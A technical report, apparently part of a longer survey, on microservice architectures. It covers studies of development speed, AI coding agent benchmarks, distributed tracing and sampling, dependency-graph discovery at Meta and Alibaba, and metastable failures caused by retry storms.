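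The researchers expected the microservice projects to be faster but found no significant difference, even after adjusting for things like project size and number of developers. However, their sample was too small to show whether the two kinds of project are equally fast. Before collecting their data, they had calculated that they would need 246 microservice projects and 983 monoliths for an 80% chance of detecting a small effect. Most candidates failed their selection criteria, for example because activity had declined or nobody had closed any issues. They estimated that the remaining projects gave them a 5.5% chance of detecting an effect, barely above the 5% chance that such a test reports a difference when none exists.

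The time it takes to close an issue is also a rough measure of how well people understand a system. A bug may stay open for 90 days because it is hard to find, or because nobody looked at it for most of that time.

Saarimäki and colleagues also describe an earlier study of a large company that put changes into use sooner and deployed more often after adopting microservices. The earlier study's researchers attributed this to teams becoming more independent, but did not claim to have shown cause and effect. Their result is compatible with the eye-tracking experiment. If the payment team can release its work without waiting for four other teams, the company may deliver changes sooner even if each programmer takes longer to find the right code.

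### AI coding agents

Some newer evidence comes from AI coding agents, which can read, edit and test software with little supervision. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave agents 65 tasks that required making a whole microservice system faster. The most common failure was a change that worked correctly and broke no rules but did not speed up the system. In these cases the agent could write the code but had trouble finding which part of the system to speed up. For example, an agent working on the online shop might halve the price service's time from 20 milliseconds to 10, while the customer still waits 800 milliseconds for the payment service.

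In *WideSWE*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 120 real features and bug fixes that each required changes in at least two code repositories. The repositories belonged to related projects but were not necessarily services. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, fully completed 42.5% of the tasks and got at least one repository right in 83%.

Most of that gap would be expected even if coordinating changes across repositories added no difficulty, because a task with more parts has more chances to fail. The agent succeeded in 64% of individual repositories, and the tasks involved about two repositories on average. If success in one repository were independent of success in the other, the agent would get both right about 40% of the time (0.64 × 0.64), which is close to what it achieved.

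Some of the failures did come from the connections. In 26 of the 69 tasks that the best agent failed, it didn't recognize everything that needed changing. One feature required changes to Go, Python and Ruby code, but the agent changed only the Go code. In another task, it wrote both the sender and the receiver of an error report, and made both use plain text where the task called for structured information. The two sides matched and the agent's own tests repeated the mistake, so the tests passed.

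The researchers then tried giving the agent one repository at a time. Of 89 tasks, it completed 32 this way and 36 when it could see all the repositories together, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It completed more bug fixes when it worked on repositories separately (13 versus 10) and more new features when it could see them all (26 versus 19). Seeing them all let the agent copy how a related repository had solved the same problem, but it sometimes overlooked a repository that needed work. That can't happen when the agent starts inside a particular repository, because someone has already worked out that the repository needs to change.

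## How does tracing reconstruct what one request did?

The students who debugged TrainTicket took about half as long to find an interaction fault with traces as with plain logs. Ordinary logs and metrics describe one component at a time, which makes it very hard to connect events on either side of a boundary, as Mace, Roelke and Fonseca note in *Pivot Tracing*. Slack, which built its own tracing tool, says that without one, engineers collect logs and metrics from several services and reconstruct the chain of events in their heads. Distributed tracing automates this by labelling each record with the request it belongs to.

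### Following one checkout

When a customer presses "Buy", the request goes first to the cart service. Like the other services, that service contains a tracing library, code that emits trace data. The request has no trace identifier yet, so the library creates one, a random number so long that two requests will almost never share it. The library also opens a span, a timed record of one piece of work, such as charging a card. Each span has its own identifier.

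The cart service then calls the price service, and the library adds a line to the outgoing request. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the main standards body for the web, sets the format of this line. One of its examples is

`traceparent: 00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

The 00 is the format version. The next 32 characters are the trace identifier, the 16 after that identify the caller's span, and the final 01 means the caller may be recording this request.

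The library in the price service reads the line, opens a span under the same trace identifier, and records the cart's span as its parent. If the price service calls another service, it passes on the same trace identifier but replaces the cart's span identifier with its own. Engineers call this context propagation. Each service only needs to record which span called it, so none needs a record of the whole route.

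The services send their finished spans separately to a central collector, which groups the spans that share a trace identifier and attaches each one to its parent. The result is a tree. For one slow checkout it might look like this, with times in milliseconds after the request arrived:

| Span | Work | Parent | Start | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cart: check out | none | 0 | 900 | 900 |
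| B | Price: total the basket | A | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| C | Stock: reserve the shoes | A | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| D | Payment: charge the card | A | 60 | 860 | 800 |
| E | Payment: wait for the bank | D | 80 | 840 | 760 |
| F | Email: send the receipt | A | 860 | 890 | 30 |

Span A is the longest only because it contains all the others. To find the slow step, an engineer subtracts the time a span's children took from the span's total duration. The cart service's own work took 900 − (20 + 30 + 800 + 30) = 20 milliseconds, and the payment service's took 800 − 760 = 40. The payment service spent the other 760 waiting for the bank, so rewriting all its code would save at most 40 milliseconds. The trace can't show why the bank was slow, because the bank doesn't send its spans to the shop.

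### Dapper

Many companies built tracing systems after Google published the design of its own in *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010). Google had by then used Dapper for more than two years. The paper's main example is a web search, where one query may go to hundreds of servers that each search part of the index, and to other services that check spelling or look for images, news and advertisements. An engineer who notices that searches are slow may be unable to guess which service is responsible. The set of services changes from week to week, a different team maintains each one, and a service may be slow only because another application is using it heavily.

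Sigelman and colleagues wanted to trace almost everything, all the time, without extra work from programmers. They thought tracing would often break if it relied on every team's cooperation. Nearly all of Google's services used the same few libraries to call each other and to schedule work, so the researchers put the tracing code there. It took fewer than 1,000 lines of C++ and fewer than 800 of Java, and they estimated that nearly every program Google ran in production could then produce traces. Only 40 C++ and 33 Java applications, out of thousands, needed programmers to pass on the trace context by hand.

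Clocks on different machines can disagree, which makes it hard to put spans in order. Dapper's analysis tools use the fact that neither a request nor a reply can arrive before it is sent. Suppose the payment service's clock is a second fast. Its span would seem to start at 1,060 milliseconds, after the whole checkout had ended. But by its own clock, the cart sent the call at 60 milliseconds and got the reply at 860, so the payment span must fall between those times.

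Creating a span took about 200 nanoseconds, but the time added up in a system that handled many requests. When the team traced every request on a web search cluster, average response time rose by 16.3% and throughput fell by 1.5%. Tracing one request in 16 raised response time by 2.1%, within the measurement error. The first production version traced one request in 1,024, and the team could not detect a slowdown at that rate. Google's clusters still generated more than a terabyte of trace data a day.

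About 200 engineers used Dapper's main interface on a typical weekday. A team rebuilding a service that reviews advertisements found calls that ran one after another for no reason, often in code other teams had written. It also found queries to the master database that a read-only copy could have handled with fewer resources. The team estimated that Dapper had helped it cut response times by a factor of about 100. Web search engineers found inefficient query patterns caused by unintended interactions between services. These were often easy to fix but had been hard to find before Dapper.

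The people who built Dapper chose these examples and had no comparison group of teams working without it. They did acknowledge that even Google's best engineers "routinely guess wrong" about the causes of slow responses in large systems, and that Dapper had generally been more useful for performance problems than for finding faults.

Engineers at Google also used Dapper to check that applications handling sensitive data did not communicate with unauthorized components. Sigelman and colleagues say this gives more assurance than auditing the source code. Traces would only partly satisfy the card company's auditor, who wants to know that the shop never stores card numbers. They could show that the email service had been calling the payment service when it shouldn't, but not that a permitted call contained a card number, because Dapper leaves out the contents of calls for privacy unless a programmer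 chooses to add them.

### Which requests to keep

Dapper uses head sampling, which randomly selects requests to trace as they enter the system. The choice travels with the request, so either every service records its span or none does, and the trace has no random gaps. Head sampling adds little overhead, but the choice comes before anyone can know whether the request will fail.

Suppose a system traces each request with probability *p*, and *k* requests fail. The chance of missing one failure is 1 − *p*, and the chance of missing all of them is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of catching at least one is

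1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Some of Google's busiest services traced one request in 10,000. If 1,000 requests fail, the chance of tracing at least one of them is about 9.5%. It takes about 6,900 failures to reach an even chance, and about 30,000 to reach 95%.

Sigelman and colleagues argue that such low sampling rates rarely matter in a busy service, because anything notable that happens once will happen thousands of times. This fits the formula when a fault affects tens of thousands of requests. But if a customer's double charge happened only once, the chance that the shop traced her checkout is one in 10,000. Services with little traffic have the capacity to trace every request, and Google was moving to a scheme that raised the rate for them automatically.

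The formula also applies only when one trace is enough. When two checkouts compete for the last pair of shoes, engineers may need both traces. If the system samples requests independently, the chance of having both is *p*², or one in 100 million.

Low sampling rates were still common a decade after Dapper. *The Benefit of Hindsight* (Zhang, Xie et al., 2022) reports that Jaeger, a popular open-source tracing tool, sampled 0.1% of requests by default and that some production systems sampled as few as 0.001%. Random samples are also repetitive. In TrainTicket, according to *Gleaner* (2026), 24.3% of the paths that requests take account for 82.3% of the traces, so a random sample consists mostly of common paths and may contain none of the rare ones.

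The alternative is tail sampling, in which services record every request and the collector selects which traces to keep after each request has ended. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* describes rules such as keeping every trace that contains an error or choosing traces by their total time. With the error rule, the shop would keep the traces of all 1,000 failures if each trace contained an error.

Tail sampling takes a lot of computing capacity because the services have to produce and send data about every request, including those the collector will discard. Zhang and colleagues calculate that it needs 100 times the collector capacity of head sampling at 1%. In one of their tests, it halved the number of requests that an application could handle. OpenTelemetry warns that the sampling alone can require dozens or even hundreds of machines. The sampling rules also miss failures that have no obvious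 symptoms. For example, a double charge may consist of two quick, successful payments, which a collector that keeps only errors and slow requests would discard.

In Hindsight, a system built by Zhang and colleagues, each machine keeps its recent trace data in its own memory and sends it to the collector only if a program detects a symptom such as an error or a long delay. Recording adds only nanoseconds, so the system can record every request. However, the machines overwrite old data, perhaps after tens of seconds. A program can detect an error in that time, but the data will be gone before a customer finds a mistake on her bank statement.

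### What a trace leaves out

Even a trace that the system keeps can be incomplete. Suppose the cart service puts receipts in a queue, and a separate worker program takes each one out and calls the email service. If the programmer who built the queue didn't include the trace identifier with each receipt, the worker can't pass it on. The email service still sends the receipt and every test passes, but the tracing library starts a new trace for the call that isn't linked to the customer's request.

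Dang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Backstitch*, looked for such breaks in the services behind a major short-video platform and classified 673 of 1,133 services as having at least one. A call can lack a parent without a break, because some work, such as scheduled maintenance, doesn't belong to any customer's request. Of the 1,088 parentless calls the researchers inspected, 15.6% had lost their context, 53.3% were legitimately separate, and most of the rest came from mismatched settings. In a sample of 20 breaks, the median repair took an engineer 90 minutes, not counting review and release.

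The researchers automated much of this with an AI coding agent. The agent replays customer traffic to check whether a suspicious call depends on that traffic, finds where the code dropped the context, proposes a repair and replays the traffic again. Over 112 days, the rate of breaks that needed action fell from 20.12% to 8.55%. The repair work has to continue because programmers kept creating new breaks as they changed the software.

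A trace can also end before the work does. Sigelman and colleagues found that many of Google's services reply to their caller before all the services they depend on have finished. The email service in the table might reply "accepted" after 30 milliseconds and send the receipt a minute later, or never. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* describes optional span links, which connect the later work to the original request.

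Batching causes a different problem. To save effort, the stock service might write 50 customers' reservations to disk together. Dapper would attribute the whole write to only one traced request. There may be no single correct way to record this. An accountant working out what each customer costs would divide the write by 50, while an engineer investigating a delay would want to know that each customer waited for all of it. Sambasivan, Shafer and colleagues complained in *Principled Workflow-Centric Tracing of Distributed Systems* (2016) that it was unclear how to design tracing for such different tasks.

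A request may be delayed by other requests. If the payment service is slow because 10,000 refunds are ahead in its queue, the customer's trace shows a long payment span but not the refunds. Sigelman and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that programmers record the queue's length in the span. An engineer who saw a long queue would at least know to look for other traffic.

A trace also records the order of events but not the reasons for it. In the table, the cart service reserves the shoes after it gets the price. If neither step needs the other's result, the cart could start both at once and save 20 milliseconds. But if it started the reservation and the payment at once, the shop might charge customers for shoes it doesn't have. In both cases the trace shows only that one step followed the other, so someone has to read the cart's code or ask its programmers to find out whether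 the order matters.

An inspector who doesn't trust the programmers also can't fully rely on spans, because each program generates the spans that describe its own work. *ExecWeave* (2026) notes that, for AI agents, spans from an application can't independently establish what a tool did if nobody instrumented the tool.

### From in-house tools to an industry

Google, Facebook and other large companies built their own tracing systems, and open-source projects and vendors offered tools to everyone else. These tools used different formats. If the cart and payment services had tools from different vendors, a trace could break between them, and a company that wanted to change vendors had to remove the old vendor's code from its programs. OpenTracing and OpenCensus each tried to set a standard, but the two overlapped, and in May 2019 the projects merged to form OpenTelemetry.

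OpenTelemetry is now the usual choice. In May 2026 its host, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, promoted it to "graduated" status, a sign that the foundation considers it ready for wide use. *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026) reports more than 12,000 contributors from over 2,800 companies. OpenTelemetry's JavaScript package had more than 1.36 billion downloads in a year, but downloads are a poor measure of the number of users because one team's automated build system may download the same package many times a day.

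Surveys give a better but imprecise estimate of how many companies use it. Grafana Labs' *Observability Survey* collected 1,363 responses between October 2025 and January 2026. Half the respondents used OpenTelemetry for traces, 57% for metrics and 48% for logs. Grafana Labs sells observability tools and recruited respondents through its own community and at industry events, so these shares are probably higher than in the whole software industry.

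Cost was the most common criterion for choosing tools, named by 65% of respondents, and it also ranked first in the previous year's Grafana Labs survey. Half expected to spend more on observability in the following year, mostly because they planned to use it more widely. Only about a quarter of those expecting an increase blamed higher bills from vendors. Complexity was the most common concern about observability (38%), ahead of cost (31%). Investors seem to expect the spending to continue. Dash0, a vendor whose tools work with OpenTelemetry data, raised $110 million in 2026 at a valuation of $1 billion.

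Moving and storing trace data is a greater burden than the delay tracing adds to a request. *WasmLens* (2026) measured that delay in programs built from components in a portable format called WebAssembly. Each time a request crossed from one component to another, tracing added about 5 microseconds if programmers had written the tracing code by hand and about 10 if a tool had inserted it. At the higher figure, 500 crossings in a row would add only 5 milliseconds. *Mint* (2024) found that tracing at Alibaba added as much as 102 megabytes of traffic per minute between machines and required costly storage.

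Engineers also have to set up and maintain the tools. CNCF's *The tools are ready* (2026) reports a survey of 407 practitioners in which 46.7% of organizations ran two or three observability tools side by side, and only 7.4% had a single unified view. An engineer investigating a double charge may therefore have good traces in one tool and good logs in another, and still have to match them by hand. Configuring dashboards and alerts was the biggest setup challenge for 54% of respondents, ahead of any missing feature. Most teams (81%) were satisfied with their tools, but 63% were open to switching.

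### How well tracing meets engineers' needs

For *Enjoy your observability*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2021) interviewed 25 engineers at ten companies about how they use tracing. Eight companies traced their systems, and each covered at least 90% of its services. The untraced services were mostly old ones that were hard to instrument, or ones that the engineers considered unimportant. The researchers looked for people who knew about tracing, so eight out of ten is not an estimate of how common tracing is.

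The two companies without tracing had the smallest systems. One had about 40 services and planned to add tracing. The other had 10 to 20 services and didn't plan to add it, because its requests passed through only two or three services and tracing didn't seem worth the investment. Li and colleagues concluded that developers of small systems can usually understand how the services interact and find the faulty one without traces.

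All eight companies with tracing used it to see where time went in a request and to look for the causes of faults, and seven used it to map dependencies between services. They relied mainly on charts and simple statistics, so a person still had to interpret the results. Engineers also struggled to combine traces with other data. For example, if a machine reported its memory use once a minute, engineers could match that figure only roughly to a request that lasted less than a second.

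The engineers said that incomplete or erroneous traces were common, particularly in large systems where different teams built services at different times with different technology. These are also the systems where engineers most need traces. A company may cover 98% of its services, as three of the eight did, and still have many broken traces, because one service that fails to pass on the trace context can disconnect everything it calls from the trace.

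### Does tracing make up for decomposition?

Tracing is good evidence that engineers can make the behaviour of a large decomposed system visible. Google did it with fewer than 2,000 lines of core code, and engineers used the results to find problems they had guessed wrong about. Decomposition helps in one respect, because services call each other through a library, which gives engineers an obvious place to record every call. The sections of a monolith call each other directly, so somebody has to decide which calls are worth recording. A decomposed system with good tracing may therefore have a better record of its internal traffic than an ordinary monolith, although programmers can add tracing to a monolith too.

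But dividing a program into services does not produce this record, and it removes some of what programmers had before. Even without a tracing system, a monolith that crashes can usually print the chain of calls that led to the crash. In a decomposed system that chain runs through several programs, and each has to pass on the context correctly. Dang and colleagues call broken context "a structural consequence of microservice architecture", because many teams each handle part of the path and nobody owns all of it. This may be slightly overstated, since their examples include queues and callbacks inside a single service, which a monolith can also have.

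Dapper worked across so many of Google's services because nearly all of them called each other through one library, so a small team could add tracing to thousands of programs it had never read. The short-video platform has shared libraries too, and its traces break mainly where programmers have moved work in ways those libraries don't cover. Services are attractive partly because each team can choose its own languages and tools, but every unusual choice adds another place where a trace can break.

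## Can operators find out which services depend on which?

A trace shows which services took part in one request. But before the shop's stock team changes the stock service's interface, it needs to know every service that ever calls the stock service, because any of them might break. Engineers can map these links in a dependency graph, which they build by reading code and configuration, recording network connections, or merging many traces. Each method misses different links.

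### Reading code and configuration

Static analysis examines a system's files without running the system. In the shop, a tool might find the line in the price service that requests stock levels, then look in a settings file for the address it uses. This can reveal a dependency that no customer has triggered yet, though it can't show how often that line runs, or whether it runs at all.

*Comparison of Static Analysis Architecture Recovery Tools for Microservice Applications* (Schneider, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2024) tested static analysis tools on 17 small Java applications, using a verified list of the links between their services. Of the eight tools meant to find links, three found none and two found fewer than ten. The best found 320 of the 385 links and reported 27 that didn't exist. Adding a second tool's results raised the number of real links found to 373, but also raised the number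 of false ones to 412. An engineer using both tools would have to check 785 reported links by hand and discard more than half.

Many of the tools rely on deployment files, which list the programs a machine should start. These files are quick to read, but 65 of the 182 components in the test applications didn't appear in them. Schneider and colleagues still think better-built versions of the existing tools could find almost everything, since all the components the tools missed looked possible to detect.

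That may be true of small programs in one language. *Using Microservice Telemetry Data for System Dynamic Analysis* (2022) says the major challenge for static analysis is that it depends on particular languages and that the code is scattered. Meta's services, for example, use 16 languages. *The Microservice Dependency Matrix* (2023) maps dependencies in data as well as calls, but leaves systems written in several languages to future work.

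Static analysis also has gaps inside a single program. *DyPyBench* (2024) compared two kinds of function-call maps for 39 Python projects, static ones made by reading the code and others made by running the tests. The static maps had many more links but lacked many that the tests had used. Even with all the code in one place, programmers working on a monolith can't assume they have a complete map either.

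### Recording network connections

When one service connects to another, the operating system on each machine handles the connection. A small monitoring program inside the operating system can record which program connected to which, whatever languages they are written in, without any changes to the services.

*Zero-Instrumentation Dependency Discovery for Guided Microservice Migration Using eBPF* (2026) reports that its eBPF-based method found 32 links among 20 services in three minutes. The researchers wrote the test system themselves and sent it requests at a fixed rate, so most of the busiest links carried almost exactly the same traffic. They acknowledge that they have no evidence about rarely used links.

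A record of connections can also miss dependencies between services. If the cart service puts receipts in a queue and the email service collects them, both connect to the queue and neither connects to the other. Similarly, if services share a table of orders, the record shows only their connections to the database.

### Merging traces

Each span records its parent, so a program can read thousands of traces, draw a link wherever a span and its parent belong to different services, and discard the duplicates. The slow checkout described earlier would contribute four links, from the cart service to the price, stock, payment and email services.

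The resulting graph depends on what the system did during the recording. *Evaluating Asynchronous Semantics in Trace-Discovered Resilience Models* (2025) applied this method to OpenTelemetry's demonstration shop and found between 22 and 30 links, depending on the run, so the smallest graph missed at least eight. The researchers didn't check the graphs against a hand-maintained list of correct links, because such lists go out of date and documentation can omit retries, fallbacks and background jobs.

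Researchers can measure what sampling misses when they have a correct list of dependencies. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) used sampled traces to infer which services should restart together after a fault. On a test application with a known call graph, the inferred groups had 94% recall, and sampling caused the missing 6%. The researchers could not repeat this check on data from Alibaba and Meta, because nobody has a correct graph for those systems.

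Broken traces also remove links from the graph, and one break can hide others further along the path. Dang and colleagues found this when they repaired the short-video platform's traces in rounds. Among the services behind its main feed, they found 586 with a newly visible break in the first round and 637 in the second, partly because the first repairs had exposed deeper calls. In the next four rounds they found 414, 157, 51 and 37. Before the repairs, engineers could not have told from the graph how much of it was missing.

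### A link that escapes a day of traces

Suppose the shop handles 20,000 checkouts a day. The cart service normally asks the email service to send receipts. But in about one in 50,000 checkouts, the bank accepts a payment and then reverses it, and the payment service asks the email service to notify the customer. The payment service therefore depends on the email service, but calls it only once every two or three days.

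The chance of catching this link follows the same formula as the chance of catching a failure. If the shop traces a share *s* of its checkouts and a share *r* use the link, the chance that *n* checkouts leave at least one trace of it is

1 − (1 − *sr*)^*n*.

| Period | Tracing 1% of checkouts | Tracing every checkout |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.4% | 33% |
| One week | 2.8% | 94% |
| One year | 77% | over 99.9% |

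An email team that relied on a day of sampled traces would almost certainly conclude that only the cart service calls the email service. The team could then change the email service's interface, warn only the cart team, and accidentally stop the payment service from telling customers about reversed payments. Recording every network connection for a day would probably miss the payment service's call too. Someone reading the payment service's code might find the call in minutes, if they thought to look there.

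The formula overstates how easily operators can find links that aren't used at random. If the shop uses a link only for its year-end accounts, or only when another service is down, no amount of ordinary traffic in June will reveal it.

Large systems contain many services that are seldom called. *Complexity at Scale* (Winchester, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analysed 14 days of calls at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, and found that 21% of services received fewer than ten. If a company traced 1% of requests at random, a service that received nine calls, each from a different request, would have about a 9% chance of appearing in the traces.

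### What counts as a service at Meta

Meta's dependency graph is large and keeps changing. On the day Huye and colleagues examined most closely, its 18,500 active services ran as more than 12 million instances, or separate copies. Each service's developers decide how to build and maintain it, and nobody coordinates the overall structure. Over 22 months, 180,000 new service names appeared, about 270 a day, and 89.7% of them were later retired.

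Most of this turnover is weak evidence of how fast Meta's software was changing. On an average day, about 60% of the service names came from the machine-learning platform that registers each tenant's model separately so that Meta's scheduling software can start, stop and scale each one independently. Of the services that used names in unusual ways like this, 54% disappeared within a week, compared with 7.7% of ordinary services.

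Other software had the opposite problem. A system that schedules machine-learning training appeared as one service with more than 270,000 instances, and some databases also appeared as single services despite their internal complexity. Huye and colleagues had no systematic way to find such cases. They noticed the machine-learning platform because so many names followed the same pattern, and then asked Meta's engineers what it was.

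These choices change which services look important. A store of passwords and other credentials had the most callers, 14,084, but 78% of them were services with unusual names. Without those, a different service came first, with 2,968 callers. An operator who counted names to find out how many parts of the business depend on the credential store would get a very misleading answer.

The number of links is uncertain too. Huye and colleagues give two figures for the same day and don't explain the difference: "over 180,000" in their list of findings and 393,622 in the detailed analysis, which draws on logs of calls between services instead of traces. Their own averages favor the lower figure. Services that made calls had an average of 12 others that they called, so even if all 18,500 made calls, there would be only about 222,000 links. The figure of 393,622 is therefore probably too high. With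 180,000 links, about one possible link in 1,900 was in use, instead of one in 870. (The 180,000 new service names are a separate count.)

### What a service's name predicts

An operator without a complete graph can still learn a lot from individual services, because most are simple. The median service at Meta accepts only one kind of request, and 99% accept 26 or fewer. Among services that call others, the median calls only four, so the team responsible for it can probably keep a list of them.

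Names also help to predict those calls. Huye and colleagues tested this on traces from three activities: managing advertisements, fetching notifications, and ranking items such as posts. Depending on the activity, 53% to 73% of combinations of service name and request type either made no further calls or always made just one, and the name strongly predicted this. All of these services either were databases or called them.

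Most of the combinations that made calls had one set of services that they called in more than half of their executions. This was true of 72% of them for notifications, 80% for advertisements and 82% for ranking. The remaining executions are harder to predict. For advertisements and notifications, the average combination called 28 different sets of services. The less common sets mainly contained services that the caller used only once, and were not just the most common set with a few additions.

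Names were poor predictors of how many calls a service would make, or whether it would make them one after another or all at once. Knowing which services it called helped predict the order. For example, a service that calls both a key server and a database may need to get a key before it can read the data. An operator could therefore guess well which teams to warn before changing a service, but not how much traffic the change would cause.

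The traces were least complete where the call paths were deepest. Sometimes a caller's record showed that it had sent a request, but there was no record from the receiving service, because the tracing system had limited its data collection, the records were lost, or nobody had added tracing to that service. In the ranking traces, 80% of the call paths that reached the third level ended this way. Most ranking traces were too shallow to be affected, but an operator mapping services far from the customer would have much less data. Except for some database calls, the traces alone could not show what came after the missing record.

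### Alibaba's graph from minute to minute

Winchester and colleagues found about 65,000 services at Alibaba and 543,948 links between them. They concluded that Alibaba's services were about ten times more sparsely connected than Meta's, and suggested that Meta's services might each do more. The comparison appears to use the higher count of Meta's links. With the lower count, the gap is only about fourfold, mostly because Alibaba had 3.5 times as many services, which gave each one more possible links. By that count, the average number of links per service was similar, at 8.4 for Alibaba and 9.7 for Meta.

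Merging 14 days of calls into one graph also distorts the picture of any particular moment. Winchester and colleagues call the merged graph the "static view", although it comes from recorded calls, not source code. They compared it with graphs of each minute. The service with the 26th-highest number of callers in the merged graph ranked only 4,809th by average number of callers per minute. The service that called the fifth-highest number of others ranked 19,774th by average number of services called per minute. Both had links to a great many services over the two weeks, but used few of them at a time.

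The two kinds of graph suit different tasks. A team about to change an interface needs the merged graph, because a service that calls the interface only once a fortnight can still break. An engineer trying to find out why checkouts are slow right now would do better with a graph of the last few minutes, since most links in the merged graph aren't in use at that moment. The merged graph also shows a link that carried one call the same way as a link that carried a billion, unless someone adds call counts to it. At Alibaba, 1% of the services received 87% of all calls.

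Alibaba's services changed more slowly than Meta's names did. Among the roughly 28,000 services that don't store data themselves, 64 appeared and 157 disappeared during the two weeks. That is less than 1%, so a dependency graph would stay mostly accurate for a while, but the 64 new services alone outnumber all the services in many test systems used in research.

### Repairing the data that researchers use

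Researchers without access to a large company usually work with small test systems such as TrainTicket, which can be unrealistic. DOCC Lab, a research group at Tufts University, interviewed 12 practitioners and learned that real systems can contain cycles, in which a service indirectly calls itself, and that the popular test systems have none. Alibaba's published traces from 2021 and 2022 are therefore valuable. Meta has released only summaries of its traces.

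*Systemizing and Mitigating Topological Inconsistencies in Alibaba’s Microservice Call-graph Datasets* (Huye, Liu and Sambasivan, 2024) found at least one inconsistency in 99.48% of the 2021 traces in this data. Most of the inconsistencies were minor, such as a call recorded once instead of twice. But 35% of the 2021 traces and 11% of the 2022 traces were entirely missing at least one call in the middle of a path. In other cases, a service had given several calls the same identifier.

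Their repair tool, Casper, exploits the way Alibaba numbers its calls. Each identifier contains the identifier of the call before it, so call 0.1.1 comes directly after call 0.1. Suppose the shop used this scheme and its records showed only two calls:

- 0.1, from cart to price
- 0.1.1.1, from stock to email

Call 0.1.1 must have existed, because the identifier 0.1.1.1 contains it. Call 0.1 ended at the price service and call 0.1.1.1 began at the stock service, so the missing call went from price to stock. Casper adds this call to the trace, which restores the link between the two services in the graph.

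Some gaps are impossible to fill. If the price service called the stock service twice under one identifier, and the stock service then called the email service, there is no way to tell which of the two calls led to the email. Casper leaves such calls out instead of guessing.

In a sample of 2.2 million traces from 2021, 58.32% had a complete structure before repair and 83.82% after repair with Casper. In a sample of 5.1 million from 2022, the share rose from 86.42% to 98.6%. A trace counts as complete if every known call in it is connected. It may still lack the last call on a path, because no later identifier points to that call and so nobody can tell from the data that it happened.

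Researchers who don't repair the traces can either build them without checking for errors or discard every trace with a structural error, but both methods distort the results. The average 2021 trace contained 33 calls after repair, compared with 29 without checking and 12 after discarding. Discarding distorts the average more because longer traces are more likely to contain an error. If each call had a 1% chance of a bad record, 90% of ten-call traces would survive, but only 13% of 200-call traces would. A researcher who kept only clean traces would conclude that Alibaba's requests were much simpler than they are.

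This casts doubt on some published work. Huye and colleagues single out an influential 2021 analysis of Alibaba's services by Luo and colleagues, which used a larger set of traces that included the public 2021 data. The analysis doesn't mention the errors, so its findings about the size and shape of requests may be wrong. Other researchers use the traces to generate artificial systems for experiments, as in *A Microservice Graph Generator with Production Characteristics* (2024). Any gaps they don't repair can carry over into those systems.

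The 2022 data is safer but still has the problem. Winchester and colleagues used it to show that requests for the same function can take very different paths. Among functions that used one path more than three-quarters of the time, 35% of the other paths shared less than half of their calls with the usual one. They acknowledge that much of the data is missing, but argue that the same calls are missing every time, so comparisons between paths remain fair. They left the supporting analysis out of the paper for lack of space. If some services lost records only occasionally, part of the variety they found would come from the recording and not from the software.

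Most companies could not use Casper's method on their own traces, because an OpenTelemetry span records only its immediate parent, not its whole position in the request. If a span in the middle of a path is lost, the remaining spans don't contain enough information to reconstruct it.

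## How can a system fail when every part works as designed?

Even a complete dependency graph may not show how services affect each other when one slows down. Some large outages begin with a brief disturbance, such as a surge of customers, and continue for hours after it passes because the services' normal reactions to the slowdown keep the system overloaded. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues called this pattern a metastable failure in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021). Drawing on a decade of experience with very large systems, they wrote that it can happen without broken hardware, wrong settings or software bugs. An engineer who inspected each service separately might find nothing to correct.

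### Stable, vulnerable and stuck

Bronson and colleagues describe three states. A stable system has a low enough load to recover by itself from any temporary overload. A vulnerable system copes with its normal load, but a large enough disturbance, called the trigger, could push it into the third state, metastable failure. It then remains overloaded and does little useful work even after the trigger has gone. A feedback loop called the sustaining effect keeps it in this state, because the overload either creates more work or reduces the system's capacity.

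Operators often run systems in the vulnerable state because it is cheaper. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. Adding a cache (a fast store of recent answers) that handles 90% of requests lets the system serve 3,000 a second. But if the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 requests a second go to the database, ten times what it can handle. The requests time out before the application gets any answers to put back in the cache, so the cache stays nearly empty and the database stays overloaded.

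Bronson and colleagues consider the feedback loop the root cause, not the trigger, because many triggers can start the same loop. Even if the operator prevents whatever emptied the cache from happening again, some other event could still empty it.

### A retry storm in numbers

Researchers have paid most attention to loops caused by retries. Huang and colleagues illustrate such a loop with a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. Another program on the same machine briefly reduces the service's capacity to 600. The last column below follows from the other two.

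| Stage | Capacity per second | Load per second | Queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 1,000 | 700 | Stays short |
| Capacity drops | 600 | 700 | Grows by 100 a second |
| Clients start to retry | 600 | 1,400 | Grows by 800 a second |
| Capacity returns | 1,000 | 1,400 | Grows by 400 a second |

Suppose the clients (the programs sending requests) wait one second for a reply, then retry once. After about six seconds at reduced capacity, 600 requests are waiting, which take the service a full second to process. New requests now time out, so clients send each one twice and the load doubles. When capacity returns, the service completes 1,000 requests a second, but its replies arrive after the clients have stopped waiting. Brooker's *Metastability and Distributed Systems* describes a system in this condition as "Working, but broken."

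The condition for such a storm is simple to derive. Let *L* be the number of new requests per second, *C* the capacity, and *r* the number of times a client retries a failed request. If every attempt fails, clients send each request 1 + *r* times, so the total load is (1 + *r*)*L*. The overload can then outlast its trigger if

(1 + *r*)*L* > *C*.

In the example, *r* is 1, so the load is 2 × 700 = 1,400 requests a second, which exceeds the capacity of 1,000. To be sure of ending the storm by turning customers away, the operator would have to cut new requests to below *C*/(1 + *r*), or 500 a second, even though the service had been handling 700 without trouble. With three retries, the limit would be 250. Huang and colleagues note that no level is safe with unlimited retries.

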